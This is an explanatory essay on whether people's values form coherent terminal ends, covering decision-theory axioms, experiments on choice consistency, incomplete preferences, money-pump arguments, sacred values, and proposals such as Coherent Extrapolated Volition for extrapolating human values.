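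$$R \subseteq G, \qquad T \subseteq G$$

This condition rules out options such as a job selling insurance by phone, which Ana would hate, but it can't choose between research and teaching. For that, she has to look at her other ends. She wants to live near her father, who is ill, and the research jobs in her field are all abroad. If $F$ is the set of lives in which she stays near him, then

$$R \cap F = \varnothing, \qquad T \cap F \neq \varnothing$$

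so teaching lets her keep both ends and research doesn't. Richardson's account relies on this kind of fit between a person's commitments. Ana could also make the other end more specific, by asking whether being near her father means living in the same town or visiting every month.

Ana then spends a term as a classroom assistant. She finds that she loves explaining genetics to sixteen-year-olds but has no patience with small children, so she settles on teaching biology to older pupils. She specifies her end much as Dewey described, by trying out a description of it and correcting it.

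Ana may only have been choosing a means to happiness, but happiness is at least as vague as a good career, so she would still have to decide what a happy life would be for her. The construction view raises the harder question of whether Ana had this end before she thought about it. She seems to have had part of it. Her wish for a good career already ruled out the insurance job, but it did not single out biology teaching. If her father had been healthy, she might have become a researcher and been equally true to what she wanted.

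The philosopher David Schmidtz described a type of end that people achieve by acquiring other ends. He called these *maieutic* ends, after the Greek word for midwifery. Finding a career can be one of them, since a person achieves it by coming to care about a particular line of work.

If Ana chooses an end for a reason, she seems to value it only as a means to something else. Schmidtz answers this old puzzle by separating the reason for *adopting* an end from the reason for *pursuing* it. Ana took up teaching because she wanted something to do with her life. Five years later, she stays behind after school because a pupil is struggling with genetics, without thinking about whether this helps her have a career.

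People can't simply decide to care about something, but they can decide what to spend their time on, and caring sometimes follows. Allport's student chose a course for its convenient hour and came to care about the subject. Ana can try to do deliberately what happened to the student by accident, although it may not work.

### Values that never appear on a list

The people in the examples so far could name what they want, at least after some thought. Values may also influence people by shaping which options they consider, even if they never name those values as ends.

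In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz imagines Masha, a woman who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. She no longer sees any point in keeping meat and dairy apart, and her feelings match her stated views. But when she plans lunch, she still asks whether to have meat or dairy, which may lead her to a different lunch than asking whether to have something spicy. She also still separates the Sabbath from the rest of the week and counts days from sunset.

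Aronowitz's argument uses reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a machine or an animal learns from rewards how to act. A reward is a basic score that the learner receives at a particular time. The learner uses these scores to estimate how much reward each action will bring in the long run. Ordering an ice cream brings no reward by itself, but it has a high estimated value because it leads to eating the ice cream. The rewards can seem to be the person's ends, and the long-run estimates their instrumental values.

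Before making any such estimate, the learner has to divide the world into situations and actions. Researchers call this division a *state space*. If an engineer builds a robot to escape from mazes and then chooses the simplest map that lets it do so, we can learn about the robot's goal from the map, but the map adds nothing to that goal. Aronowitz argues that people's ways of dividing up possibilities, by contrast, also come from upbringing, language and past commitments, and don't always change when their current goals do. So we can learn things about what Masha values from her state space that we can't learn from her current rewards. Aronowitz concludes that the state space is part of her valuing, and that Masha is ambivalent.

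The main alternative to Aronowitz's view is that Masha has secular values but still plans lunch in an out-of-date way. If so, she should stop asking about meat and dairy. On Aronowitz's view, she could just as well become consistent by taking her old commitments more seriously.

The evidence supports the first half of the argument better than the second. Aronowitz cites experiments in which French speakers watching videos were more likely than German speakers to mark the start of a new event when something changed direction. This suggests that people divide up what they see in ways that don't come from their current goals. But it would be odd to say that French speakers *value* changes of direction, so a division needs something more before it counts as a value. Aronowitz also knows of no experiment that has tested whether people's past values shape how they now divide up possibilities. Masha's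 reaction when someone points out her question about lunch would be some evidence. If she laughs and orders a cheeseburger, the question was probably a habit, but if she hesitates, Aronowitz's description becomes more plausible.

Some experiments come close to Masha's case because they separate what comes to mind from what people choose. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues asked people to imagine that they had just had dental surgery and couldn't eat anything moist, chewy or full of seeds. People had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. They then listed every food that had crossed their minds, and rated how much they liked each one in general and how well it suited the situation.

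Of the foods that came to mind, 66% scored above the middle of the scale for general liking, but only 49% did for suitability. Of the final choices, 85% scored above the middle for suitability. People seemed to think of foods they usually liked and then pick one that met the restrictions. In a follow-up, general liking was a better predictor of what came to mind than how often people ate the food.

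Morris and colleagues explain this by *cached* values, stored averages of how good an action has been in the past. These cost almost nothing to look up, whereas working out how good an action would be now takes time. They illustrate the advantage with a simulated agent that has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Evaluating an action costs 1 unit and performing it costs 25, so an agent that evaluates $K$ actions before each choice can make

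$$\frac{1025}{K + 25}$$

choices. If it evaluates all 1,000, it chooses perfectly but only once. If it evaluates none and trusts its cached values, it acts 41 times but often badly. If it evaluates the seven with the best cached values, it can still act 32 times. When cached values matched present values only partly, the best number to evaluate was between 2 and 12.

In another experiment, people earned between 1 and 12 points for choosing particular months of the year. They then had to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, and the experimenters stressed that the old points no longer mattered. Months that had earned more points were still more likely to come to mind ($p = 0.011$). The effect was modest. The estimate implies that the odds of the 12-point month coming to mind were about 1.4 times those of the 1-point month. The effect appeared again in two further versions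 of the experiment. There was no clear effect when people had instead lost money for every month.

In the most striking result, people choosing the dinner they *least* wanted thought of liked foods over six times as often as people choosing the dinner they most wanted thought of disliked foods. This could be partly because people like more foods than they dislike. A version with months, which avoids that problem, gave a similar but weaker result that Morris and colleagues call preliminary. All these experiments depend on people remembering what they had just thought of.

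The findings of Morris and colleagues make it quite plausible that Masha's old commitments still affect which lunches occur to her, but they don't show that she still holds those commitments as ends. When people looked for the worst dinner, past enjoyment brought their favourites to mind, and they then rejected those dinners. Morris and colleagues describe this as a habit of thought, which fits the alternative account of Masha better than it fits Aronowitz's.

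Still, a value can matter a great deal even if it only affects which options come to mind. Most shopkeepers who give the right change have not weighed honesty against a few extra coins, because cheating the customer never occurred to them. They might not list honesty if asked for their ultimate values. A survey that asked them to choose between honesty and profit would also present cheating as an option, which they would never have considered on their own.

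## What a coherent set of values would have to satisfy

People's ends can be incoherent, meaning that no single consistent ordering, or utility function, represents them all. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions a person's preferences, including those about risk, must meet for a utility function to represent them.

### Four conditions on preferences

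Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered preferences between *lotteries*. A lottery gives each possible outcome a probability, and a certain outcome is just a lottery in which that outcome has a probability of 1. Write $X \succeq Y$ if a person likes $X$ at least as much as $Y$, and $X \succ Y$ if they strictly prefer $X$. The expression $pX + (1-p)Z$ means a chance $p$ of getting $X$ and otherwise $Z$. There are four conditions, or axioms:

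| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The person can rank any two lotteries, or is indifferent between them | $X \succeq Y$ or $Y \succeq X$ |
| Transitivity | Rankings carry over from one pair to the next | If $X \succeq Y$ and $Y \succeq Z$, then $X \succeq Z$ |
| Independence | Mixing the same third lottery into both options doesn't change which is better | If $X \succ Y$, then $pX + (1-p)Z \succ pY + (1-p)Z$ |
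| Continuity | A small enough chance of a much better or much worse outcome doesn't reverse a preference | If $X \succ Y \succ Z$, then $pX + (1-p)Z \succ Y \succ qX + (1-q)Z$ for some $p$ and $q$ |

All the probabilities here lie strictly between 0 and 1. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some utility function $U$ ranks every pair of lotteries by expected utility:

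$$X \succeq Y \iff \sum_O P_X(O)\,U(O) \;\ge\; \sum_O P_Y(O)\,U(O)$$

The proof also shows how to assign the numbers. Suppose that Lena, who is choosing a career, likes research best, teaching second and unemployment least. We give research a utility of 1 and unemployment a utility of 0. We then offer her a choice between teaching for certain and a gamble between research and unemployment, and raise the chance of research until she has no preference. If that happens at 70%, teaching gets a utility of 0.7. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, so dividing one utility by another doesn't tell us how many times better one career is than another.

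The theorem doesn't show that Lena's preferences meet the axioms, that she calculates anything, or that her brain contains a utility function. If her preferences do meet the axioms, she could still have one end or fifty, because a single function can depend on any number of things. The function also doesn't separate ends from means. Economists often write utility functions for money, which most people want for what it buys. Even a perfectly coherent person would therefore need a further test to find out which of their values are terminal, such as asking whether they would still want something without its consequences.

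Let $X$ be a child alive and a dollar saved, $Y$ the child alive, and $Z$ the child dead. The continuity axiom implies that the parent would accept *some* risk of the child's death to save a dollar. A parent who drives across town with the child in the car to reach a cheaper shop accepts such a risk, whether or not they think of it that way, though the axiom can look monstrous when the risk is stated explicitly.

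Deciding how to describe the outcomes is a harder problem. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, discusses someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences look cyclic. But perhaps staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering and restful when the alternative is Rome. If these count as two different outcomes, the cycle disappears.

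If outcomes could be split without limit, any pattern of choice could count as consistent, and the axioms would rule nothing out. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as the same if it would be irrational to care about the difference between them. This seems sensible, but it means we have to judge what people may reasonably care about before we can use the axioms to tell whether their preferences are coherent.

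### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices that cause trouble for independence. Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with these prizes in millions of dollars:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Modest | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ambitious | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people choose Safe over Risky, because it guarantees a million, and Ambitious over Modest, because a 10% chance of five million looks better than an 11% chance of one million. No utility function allows both choices. Preferring Safe to Risky requires

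$$U(1) > 0.10\,U(5) + 0.89\,U(1) + 0.01\,U(0)$$

and subtracting $0.89\,U(1)$ from both sides leaves

$$0.11\,U(1) > 0.10\,U(5) + 0.01\,U(0).$$

Preferring Ambitious to Modest requires

$$0.10\,U(5) + 0.90\,U(0) > 0.11\,U(1) + 0.89\,U(0)$$

and subtracting $0.89\,U(0)$ leaves

$$0.10\,U(5) + 0.01\,U(0) > 0.11\,U(1),$$

which contradicts the result for Safe. The table makes the reason visible. Safe and Risky pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do Modest and Ambitious. On the other eleven tickets, Safe is identical to Modest and Risky to Ambitious.

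Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky put a version with smaller sums to 72 people in the 1970s. In the pair with a guaranteed prize, 82% took the guarantee, and in the other pair 83% took the option with the bigger prize. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites more recent work suggesting that choices like these may partly reflect noise or errors. Noise may well exaggerate the effect in some experiments, but errors that only make choices more random would shrink a majority towards half. They couldn't turn it into a large majority the other way.

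A defender of the axioms could describe the outcomes differently. Somebody who draws ticket 1 after choosing Risky gets nothing and also knows that they gave up a guaranteed million, which may be worse than just getting nothing. As with cowardice, we then have to ask whether that is a reasonable thing to care about.

The Allais choices are good evidence that many people lack a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, but they aren't evidence about how many terminal values people have or whether those values conflict. The only prize is money, so even a person with a single terminal value could make these choices.

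### How consistent people's choices are

Transitivity seems harder to give up than independence, but Tversky reported in 1969 that some people violate it systematically. His five gambles ranged from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00, with slightly better odds and a slightly smaller prize at each step. He showed the odds as shaded sectors of a circle, so that neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. He selected eight students who had shown signs of intransitivity in an earlier session, and had them choose between each pair 20 times over several weeks. Most tended to take the bigger prize when the gambles were neighbours and the better odds when the gambles were far apart, which produces a cycle.

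Tversky counted a student as preferring whichever gamble they chose more often. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that this can create a cycle where there isn't one. Suppose that a man's mood changes, and he is equally likely to have any of these orderings when someone asks him:

$$A \succ B \succ C, \qquad B \succ C \succ A, \qquad C \succ A \succ B$$

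He will choose A over B two-thirds of the time, B over C two-thirds of the time, and C over A two-thirds of the time. His majority choices form a cycle although he has a transitive ordering at every moment. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested a weaker condition. If a person always has *some* transitive ordering when choosing, then for any three options

$$P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) - P(A \succ C) \le 1.$$

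The man in the example barely satisfies this condition, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Regenwetter and colleagues gave 18 people updated versions of Tversky's gambles, again with 20 repetitions, and found that nearly everyone's choices satisfied it.

That undermines the older evidence for cycles, but it shows only a modest kind of coherence. Someone who flipped a coin for every choice would also pass the test, because 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is less than 1. And if a person's ordering changes from day to day, there is no single ordering that a list of terminal values could represent.

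*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) tested consistency in a much larger and more varied group of 1,182 adults, recruited from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each person divided money between two accounts 25 times, knowing that only one account, picked at random, would pay out. The exchange rate between the accounts changed each time, which let the researchers check whether any utility function could explain all 25 decisions.

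In a simpler example of such a check, apples cost €1 and pears €2 on Monday, and a shopper spends €10 on two apples and four pears. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and she spends €10 on four apples and two pears. Each day she could have bought the other day's basket for €8, so her Monday choice suggests she prefers Monday's basket and her Tuesday choice suggests the opposite. No utility function that always rises with more fruit fits both choices. The contradiction disappears if we ignore savings of up to 20%, so she scores 0.8 on the critical cost efficiency index, where 1 means perfectly consistent.

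According to Chen and colleagues, the average consistency score in the Dutch study was 0.881, so people's choices were far from random but usually not perfectly consistent. After adjusting for income, education and occupation, Choi and colleagues also found that people who scored one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth. They interpret this as a sign that consistency in the experiment reflects a general ability to make good decisions.

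Chen and colleagues give a reason to doubt how general it is. They compared the purchase records of 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain with the same customers' choices in 22 tasks similar to the Dutch ones. Average consistency scores were high in both settings, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 for monthly purchases of meat and vegetables. But the correlation between people's scores in the two settings was close to zero. Chen and colleagues also shuffled each person's spending pattern across budgets. The real choices were clearly more consistent than the shuffled ones for 77% of people in the experiment, but for only 23% in the supermarket. People buy different food in different seasons and respond to discounts, so some of the apparent inconsistency in the supermarket may only be a change in what they want to eat.

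A high score doesn't prove much about values either. Someone who always puts all the money into the account with the better exchange rate will be perfectly consistent without having thought about what the money is for. These experiments show that people can be fairly consistent when choosing between two similar goods, but not how they weigh their parents against their art.

### Options that neither beat nor tie

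When two options differ in kind, a person may have no ordering between them. *The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002) uses the choice between a career in accounting and one in skydiving. Suppose neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, any improvement to one, such as a slightly higher salary in accounting, should make it the better choice. But the improved accounting job may still not seem better than skydiving. By this reasoning, which philosophers call the *small-improvement argument*, the careers are not equally good, although neither is better.

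Chang concludes that the careers are not incomparable but *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. A second argument for this starts with a skydiving career so miserable that accounting is clearly better, which is then improved in tiny steps until it becomes the attractive one. If the two careers were comparable at the start, it would be strange for one tiny step to make them incomparable.

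Two well-known alternatives to the small-improvement argument's conclusion are that one career is better but the person doesn't know which, and that "better" is vague, as "bald" is. Chang accepts that the argument alone doesn't rule out vagueness and gives separate reasons against it. Chang is also writing about which career *is* better, whereas coherence concerns what someone *prefers*. Ignorance and vagueness are weaker rival explanations for preferences, because a person who can't tell which career they would rather have doesn't yet have a settled preference between them.

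The same pattern can occur with a person's ends. Let Lena care about two things for their own sake, interesting work and time with her family, and score her options on each out of roughly ten:

- career A, a research post, scores (8, 3);
- career B, a teaching post, scores (4, 7);
- career A-plus, the research post with a slightly better project, scores (8.1, 3).

If $w$ is the weight she puts on interesting work, an option that scores $(x_1, x_2)$ is worth

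$$U_w(x_1, x_2) = w\,x_1 + (1-w)\,x_2.$$

Suppose that she has no exact weight. Anything from 0.3 to 0.7 seems reasonable to her, and anything outside that range doesn't.

| Weight on interesting work | A | A-plus | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.50 | 4.53 | 6.10 |
| 0.5 | 5.50 | 5.55 | 5.50 |
| 0.7 | 6.50 | 6.57 | 4.90 |

A-plus beats A at every weight. B beats both research posts at 0.3 and loses to both at 0.7. If Lena prefers one option to another only when it wins at every weight she finds reasonable, then she prefers A-plus to A but has no preference between B and either of them:

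$$X \succ Y \iff U_w(X) > U_w(Y) \ \text{ for every } w \text{ in } [0.3,\,0.7]$$

So a set of utility functions can represent preferences that no single function can. Lena's preferences break only the completeness axiom. They are transitive, for example, because if X beats Y at every weight and Y beats Z at every weight, then X beats Z at every weight.

She also has no preference only while research's score for interest is between about 5.7 and 13.3. If research became interesting enough to score 14 instead of 8, it would be worth 6.3 even at a weight of 0.3, and would beat teaching at every weight. If it scored 5, it would be worth only 4.4 even at a weight of 0.7, and would lose at every weight. She may not know those limits exactly, and the model simplifies by using sharp cutoffs at weights of 0.3 and 0.7.

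The set of functions shows that A-plus is better than A whatever the weight, because it compares the two careers at the same weight each time. Giving each career a range of values instead, from 4.50 to 6.50 for A and from 4.53 to 6.57 for A-plus, would hide this because the ranges overlap almost completely. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that ranges of value can't represent parity at all, and gives a mathematical proof.

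van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, add that small-improvement cases need not be a problem for rational choice, and that they arguably become one only if a person's preferences are *complete*. Lena shows why. If her preferences were complete, her lack of a preference between A and B would have to be indifference. Since she prefers A-plus to A, she would then have to prefer A-plus to B, and she doesn't. The pattern would make her inconsistent, whereas with incomplete preferences it is just what one would expect.

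### Whether weighing two ends needs a third

Some people object that nobody can have two terminal values and weigh them against each other. They argue that Lena can compare interesting work with time with family only on a scale that measures both. In that case, they say, either one of her ends converts into the other, or both are means to whatever the scale measures.

This mistakes the rate at which Lena would trade one value for another for a third value that she holds. A pound can buy €1.20 without there being a third currency that people really want. At a weight of 0.5, Lena would give up one point of interesting work for one point of time with her family, which describes how much she cares about each. Her total of 5.5 isn't a further thing she wants, because only the work and the family time count towards it.

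Von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof fits this answer because it starts with preferences and derives utilities from them. Levy and Glimcher may be right that the brain puts all options on a common scale, but the signal it uses to compare them need not be what the person wants.

People can also settle conflicts without weighing anything. A father who leaves work when his son's school rings to say the boy is ill may simply have a rule that a sick child comes first. Such rules may or may not add up to a consistent ordering. If the father also has a rule that he never misses a court hearing, and the school rings during one, he may not know what he prefers.

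The objection is right that if a person always trades two ends at a consistent rate, an observer can treat them as amounts of one thing. Whether there are two ends or one hardly matters for predicting the person's choices until circumstances change. If Lena's family moved away for good, someone who thought she cared only about "satisfaction" might offer her more interesting work and expect her not to miss them.

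### Values that people refuse to trade

The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls a value *sacred* when a community treats it as too important to trade against ordinary goods, and he calls such an exchange a *taboo trade-off*. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock and colleagues had some people read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a transplant to save Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or on other hospital needs. Others read that the administrator had to choose between Johnny and another boy who would also die without a transplant, which Tetlock calls a *tragic* trade-off because both sides are sacred.

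People were angrier when an administrator had to choose between saving a boy, Johnny, and saving money than when he had to choose which of two boys to save. They disliked him for thinking about the first choice for a long time, even if he saved Johnny in the end, but thought better of him for taking his time over the second. So people judged him partly for being willing to consider trading Johnny for money.

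People who are outraged on Johnny's behalf clearly prefer saving him, unlike Lena, who is torn between research and teaching. So in most cases, these reactions don't show that people can't compare a child's life with money, which would make their preferences incomplete. If they would keep that preference however large the sum and however small the chance of saving him, they violate continuity, because one value always takes priority. They might also just object to putting a price on a child, whatever the result.

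Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner reported in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000) that many of these refusals don't last. People who had called a value absolute often accepted, once they had to think of counterexamples, that some benefit could justify giving way. They were also more willing to compromise if the harm was small or unlikely. Hospital spending on buildings and staff competes with spending on transplants, and Tetlock found that people become more tolerant of such choices when someone describes them vaguely or presents them as a conflict between two sacred values.

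In 2007 Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about hypothetical peace deals that required giving up something they held sacred, such as land or the right of return. Among people who treated these as absolute, adding money to the deal increased anger and support for violence. A symbolic concession from the other side, such as giving up one of its own sacred claims, reduced their opposition. An ordinary utility function over land and money would have trouble explaining this, since more money should never make a deal worse. But adding money also changes the deal's meaning from a painful compromise to a sale, and people may care about that meaning for its own sake.

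The deals were hypothetical, so people may have answered partly to declare loyalty. But posturing alone doesn't easily explain why they responded differently to money and to symbolic concessions. Together with Baron and Leshner's results, this difference suggests that "I would never trade this" sometimes expresses a real priority, but more often a strong presumption that people hadn't tested against hard cases.

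### Whether an exploiter can profit from incoherence

The usual argument that people *ought* to satisfy the axioms is that a trader could otherwise take their money. Suppose a woman prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, she starts with C and pays a penny to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. She now has what she started with and is three pence poorer. Philosophers call this a *money pump*.

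The textbook warns that this simple argument has a serious flaw. One obvious weakness is that a woman who sees the whole series coming could refuse the first trade. Gustafsson describes a pump that works even on someone who looks ahead. The woman starts with A. The trader will offer her, in turn, a slightly worse version of A, then B, then C, and will stop as soon as she accepts. She reasons backwards:

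1. At the last offer she would take C, because she prefers it to A.
2. At the offer of B she would therefore be choosing between B and ending up with C, so she would take B.
3. At the start she is therefore choosing between the slightly worse A and ending up with B. She prefers even the slightly worse A, so she takes it.

She has paid for something she could have kept for free if she had refused every offer. Gustafsson claims that rational preferences should never force a person into a choice like this, however unusual the situation, but doesn't claim that anyone is likely to meet such a trader.

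Incomplete preferences are harder to exploit. Suppose Lena has A-plus and a recruiter offers to swap it for B. She has no preference between them, so she might accept. The recruiter then offers to swap B for A, and again she might accept. If she accepts both offers, she ends up with A when she could have kept A-plus, which is better whatever weight she uses.

But Lena doesn't have to do this. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) proposes that she can avoid the loss by never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up A-plus for B, she refuses A. Since she doesn't prefer A to B, she never has to act against a preference to follow this policy. Thornley argues that the same holds for anyone whose strict preferences are transitive, who knows which trades are coming, and who can predict their own choices.

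Without the policy, Lena can lose in the example by changing weights partway through a series of choices. If she settles on a weight of 0.4, she swaps A-plus for B, because 5.8 is more than 5.04, and then keeps B. If she settles on 0.6, she never gives up A-plus. She loses only if she uses 0.4 for the first swap and 0.6 for the second, so lacking an exact weight isn't enough to cause the loss.

Gustafsson anticipates a reply of this kind and rejects it. When the recruiter offers Lena A in exchange for B, A-plus is no longer available, so in Gustafsson's view it shouldn't affect her choice. This view assumes that a rational person considers only the options still open to them, an assumption called *decision-tree separability*.

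Gustafsson then constructs a pump that is meant to force a loss. Let A-minus be slightly worse than A, and B-minus slightly worse than B. Lena has A-plus, and the recruiter will offer her A, A-minus, B and B-minus in that order, stopping when she accepts one. She has no preference between any research post and any teaching post here. Working backwards:

1. At the offer of B-minus she might accept or might keep A-plus, since she prefers neither.
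2. At the offer of B, refusing could leave her with B-minus, which is worse than B, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to B. So she should accept B.
3. At the offer of A-minus she might accept, or might refuse and end up with B.
4. At the offer of A, refusing could leave her with A-minus, which is worse than A, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to A. So she should accept A.

Lena ends up with A, although she could have kept A-plus by saying no four times. The argument is ingenious, but the caution in steps 2 and 4 is hard to accept. Lena avoids a later choice because she might choose badly, even though that choice would be up to her. If she can plan to refuse every offer and trust herself to follow the plan, she has no reason to be cautious. Gustafsson assumes that having made such a plan would give her no reason to follow it later, but people make and keep plans all the time,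 and Lena would gain by doing so.

Thornley's policy leaves Lena's preferences incomplete, even though she acts as if she prefers B to A after giving up A-plus. She does so only because of what she turned down earlier. If someone had offered her just A and B, she could have taken either, so no single weight describes how she would behave in both situations.

Thornley seems to have the stronger argument, at least about people who can remember what they have refused. Thornley also points out that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so the result weakens the case for those axioms too. People can therefore be hard to exploit without having a single utility function. And even a successful money pump would show only that people should have complete preferences, not that they do.

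For Gustafsson, completeness requires only that people be disposed to rank any two options when they compare them. They don't need to store every ranking in advance, just as a calculator doesn't store every sum. But if the ranking depends on the wording of the question, as in the experiments on prices and choices, it isn't clear which ranking the person was disposed to reach.

### Whether people have such gaps

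A gap in someone's preferences is hard to observe, because people who have to choose will choose something. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) notes that psychologists can keep the completeness axiom by studying only choices and ignoring what people say in other tasks. This simplifies the mathematics, but it means that someone who flips a coin between two careers is counted as preferring the one they end up choosing.

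In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) showed 138 people 50 menus of consumer goods and let them pick several items from each. Such choices can help to distinguish indifference from a gap in preferences. Given A, B and A-plus together, a person who is indifferent between A and B should pick only A-plus, while a person like Lena might pick A-plus and B. Most people behaved approximately as if they were maximizing a utility function, and most were indifferent between at least some goods. Completeness may therefore be close to the truth for everyday products, but it would be risky to generalise from these to careers and sacred values.

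*Choices without preferences* (2025) argues that incomplete preferences explain several well-known oddities in behaviour. One is the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it. Lena may refuse to swap a research post for a teaching post, but also refuse the reverse swap if she already has the teaching post. If her preferences were complete, this would be strange unless she were indifferent, and then a small bonus should persuade her to swap. But if she has no preference, keeping what she has is a sensible rule, and it protects her from swapping one post for another and then swapping that for a worse version of the first. The paper gives a similar explanation of coherent arbitrariness. A student whose preferences don't fix a price for a bottle of wine may let a random number decide it, and then stay consistent with that price.

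If people's preferences are incomplete, an arbitrary answer needn't be a mistake. Sher and McKenzie (2022), in *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects*, argue that requiring people to respond the same way to different descriptions of the same options presupposes complete preferences. Explaining inconsistencies by gaps in preferences suits the terminal-value view fairly well, since it leaves people's ends intact, but it is easy to overuse, because almost any inconsistency could be attributed to a gap after the fact.

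Ribeiro and Cajueiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, show that once researchers drop completeness, checking whether someone's choices fit the theory becomes computationally hard and may require infinitely many observations. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) finds incomplete and intransitive preferences together in choices under uncertainty, which is evidence that incompleteness isn't the only departure from a single ordering. A set of utility functions like Lena's can represent incompleteness but not cycles, because no weighting can rank an option above itself.

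## Whether reflection would make values coherent

People might come to have coherent preferences if they knew more and thought about their preferences for longer. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) gives the example of Francene, who prefers a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. If she realised that this left her open to a money pump, she would stop preferring Los Angeles to New York, and the cycle would disappear.

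But she could also break the cycle by giving up either of her other two preferences, so there are three consistent rankings within easy reach:

$$NY \succ SF \succ LA, \qquad SF \succ LA \succ NY, \qquad LA \succ NY \succ SF$$

Reflection could therefore make Francene's preferences coherent even if she was not bound to reach any particular ranking. This matters for the terminal-value view because, if a person's real ends are those they would have on reflection, reflection has to lead to a particular set of ends.

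### Three ways to idealise a person

The American philosopher John Rawls described a method of reflection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that he called *reflective equilibrium*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. It starts from a person's moral judgements and works like this:

1. The person sets aside judgements they made in poor conditions for moral thinking, such as in a fit of temper. Rawls calls the rest *considered judgements*.
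2. They look for general principles that fit these judgements, explain them and extend them to new cases.
3. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, they revise one or the other.
4. They continue until their principles and judgements agree.

*The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow version of the method, in which people only make their own judgements consistent, from a wide one, in which they also consider rival moral theories and the arguments for them. Someone who grew up eating meat could reach a narrow equilibrium without ever hearing an argument against eating it. Neither version assumes that anyone will reach an equilibrium, or that only one is possible.

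*Ideal-adviser theories* start from desires instead. The philosopher Dale Dorsey summarises them as saying that what is good for a person depends on what they would desire with, say, full information or full experience. Carlsmith imagines that Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, not knowing that it is an unconscious robot. To find out what is good for Alfred, we ask what he would want if he knew all the relevant facts. He would no longer care about the robot's happiness. Unlike Rawls's thinker, Alfred doesn't have to find general principles.

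Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a very powerful AI should do something similar for all of humanity. Suppose that Fred asks for box A because he guesses that it contains a diamond, when the diamond is really in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without giving him what he wants. Yudkowsky's machine would start with a model of each person's mind and whatever it knew about the world. It would then:

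1. predict what people would want if they knew more and thought faster;
2. allow for the people they wish they were, so that if Fred wanted to kill someone out of hatred, but would be horrified by this once his hatred had faded, the killing would not count as his wish;
3. allow for how people would influence one another if they had "grown up farther together";
4. check how far the predicted wishes agree, and act only where they agree strongly.

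Yudkowsky expected some of these predictions to fail, and named three ways they could. *Spread* means that a person might end up wanting any of several things. *Muddle* means that their wishes contradict one another, as when someone would reject a banana if they had one and complain if they didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are today.

A clear, strong wish held by 10% of people might block a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so agreement is not a majority vote. The machine would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes turned out to be too chaotic, it would stop safely instead of guessing. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky later described the aim as combining humanity's *possible* reflective equilibria, which allows for there being more than one. The proposal is therefore a plan for using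 whatever coherence reflection produces, which could be very little.

### Building a utility function from conflicting preferences

In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018), the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong worked out in more detail how a machine might turn one person's conflicting values into a single function. His scheme starts with partial preferences, which concern only one aspect of an outcome, such as "I like eating bacon" and "I want to keep slim". It also uses preferences about preferences, such as "short-term values are less important".

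The machine gives each of these values a weight for how strongly the person holds it. (Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, in the next section, limits what a machine can learn about this from behaviour.) It also records how far each value endorses or opposes each possible reward, such as the reward from bacon or from slimness. If $w_v$ is the weight of value $v$ and $e_v(R_j)$ is its endorsement of reward $R_j$, the combined reward is

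$$R = \sum_j \max\Big(0,\ \sum_v w_v\,e_v(R_j)\Big)\,R_j$$

Suppose a man's liking for bacon has a weight of 0.6 and his wish to be slim has a weight of 0.8. He also holds, with a weight of 0.5, that he isn't worried about how heavy he is, which counts against slimness. Slimness then gets 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, half as much as bacon. If he were so unworried that the total fell below zero, the formula would set it to zero, because not caring about being slim isn't the same as wanting to be fat.

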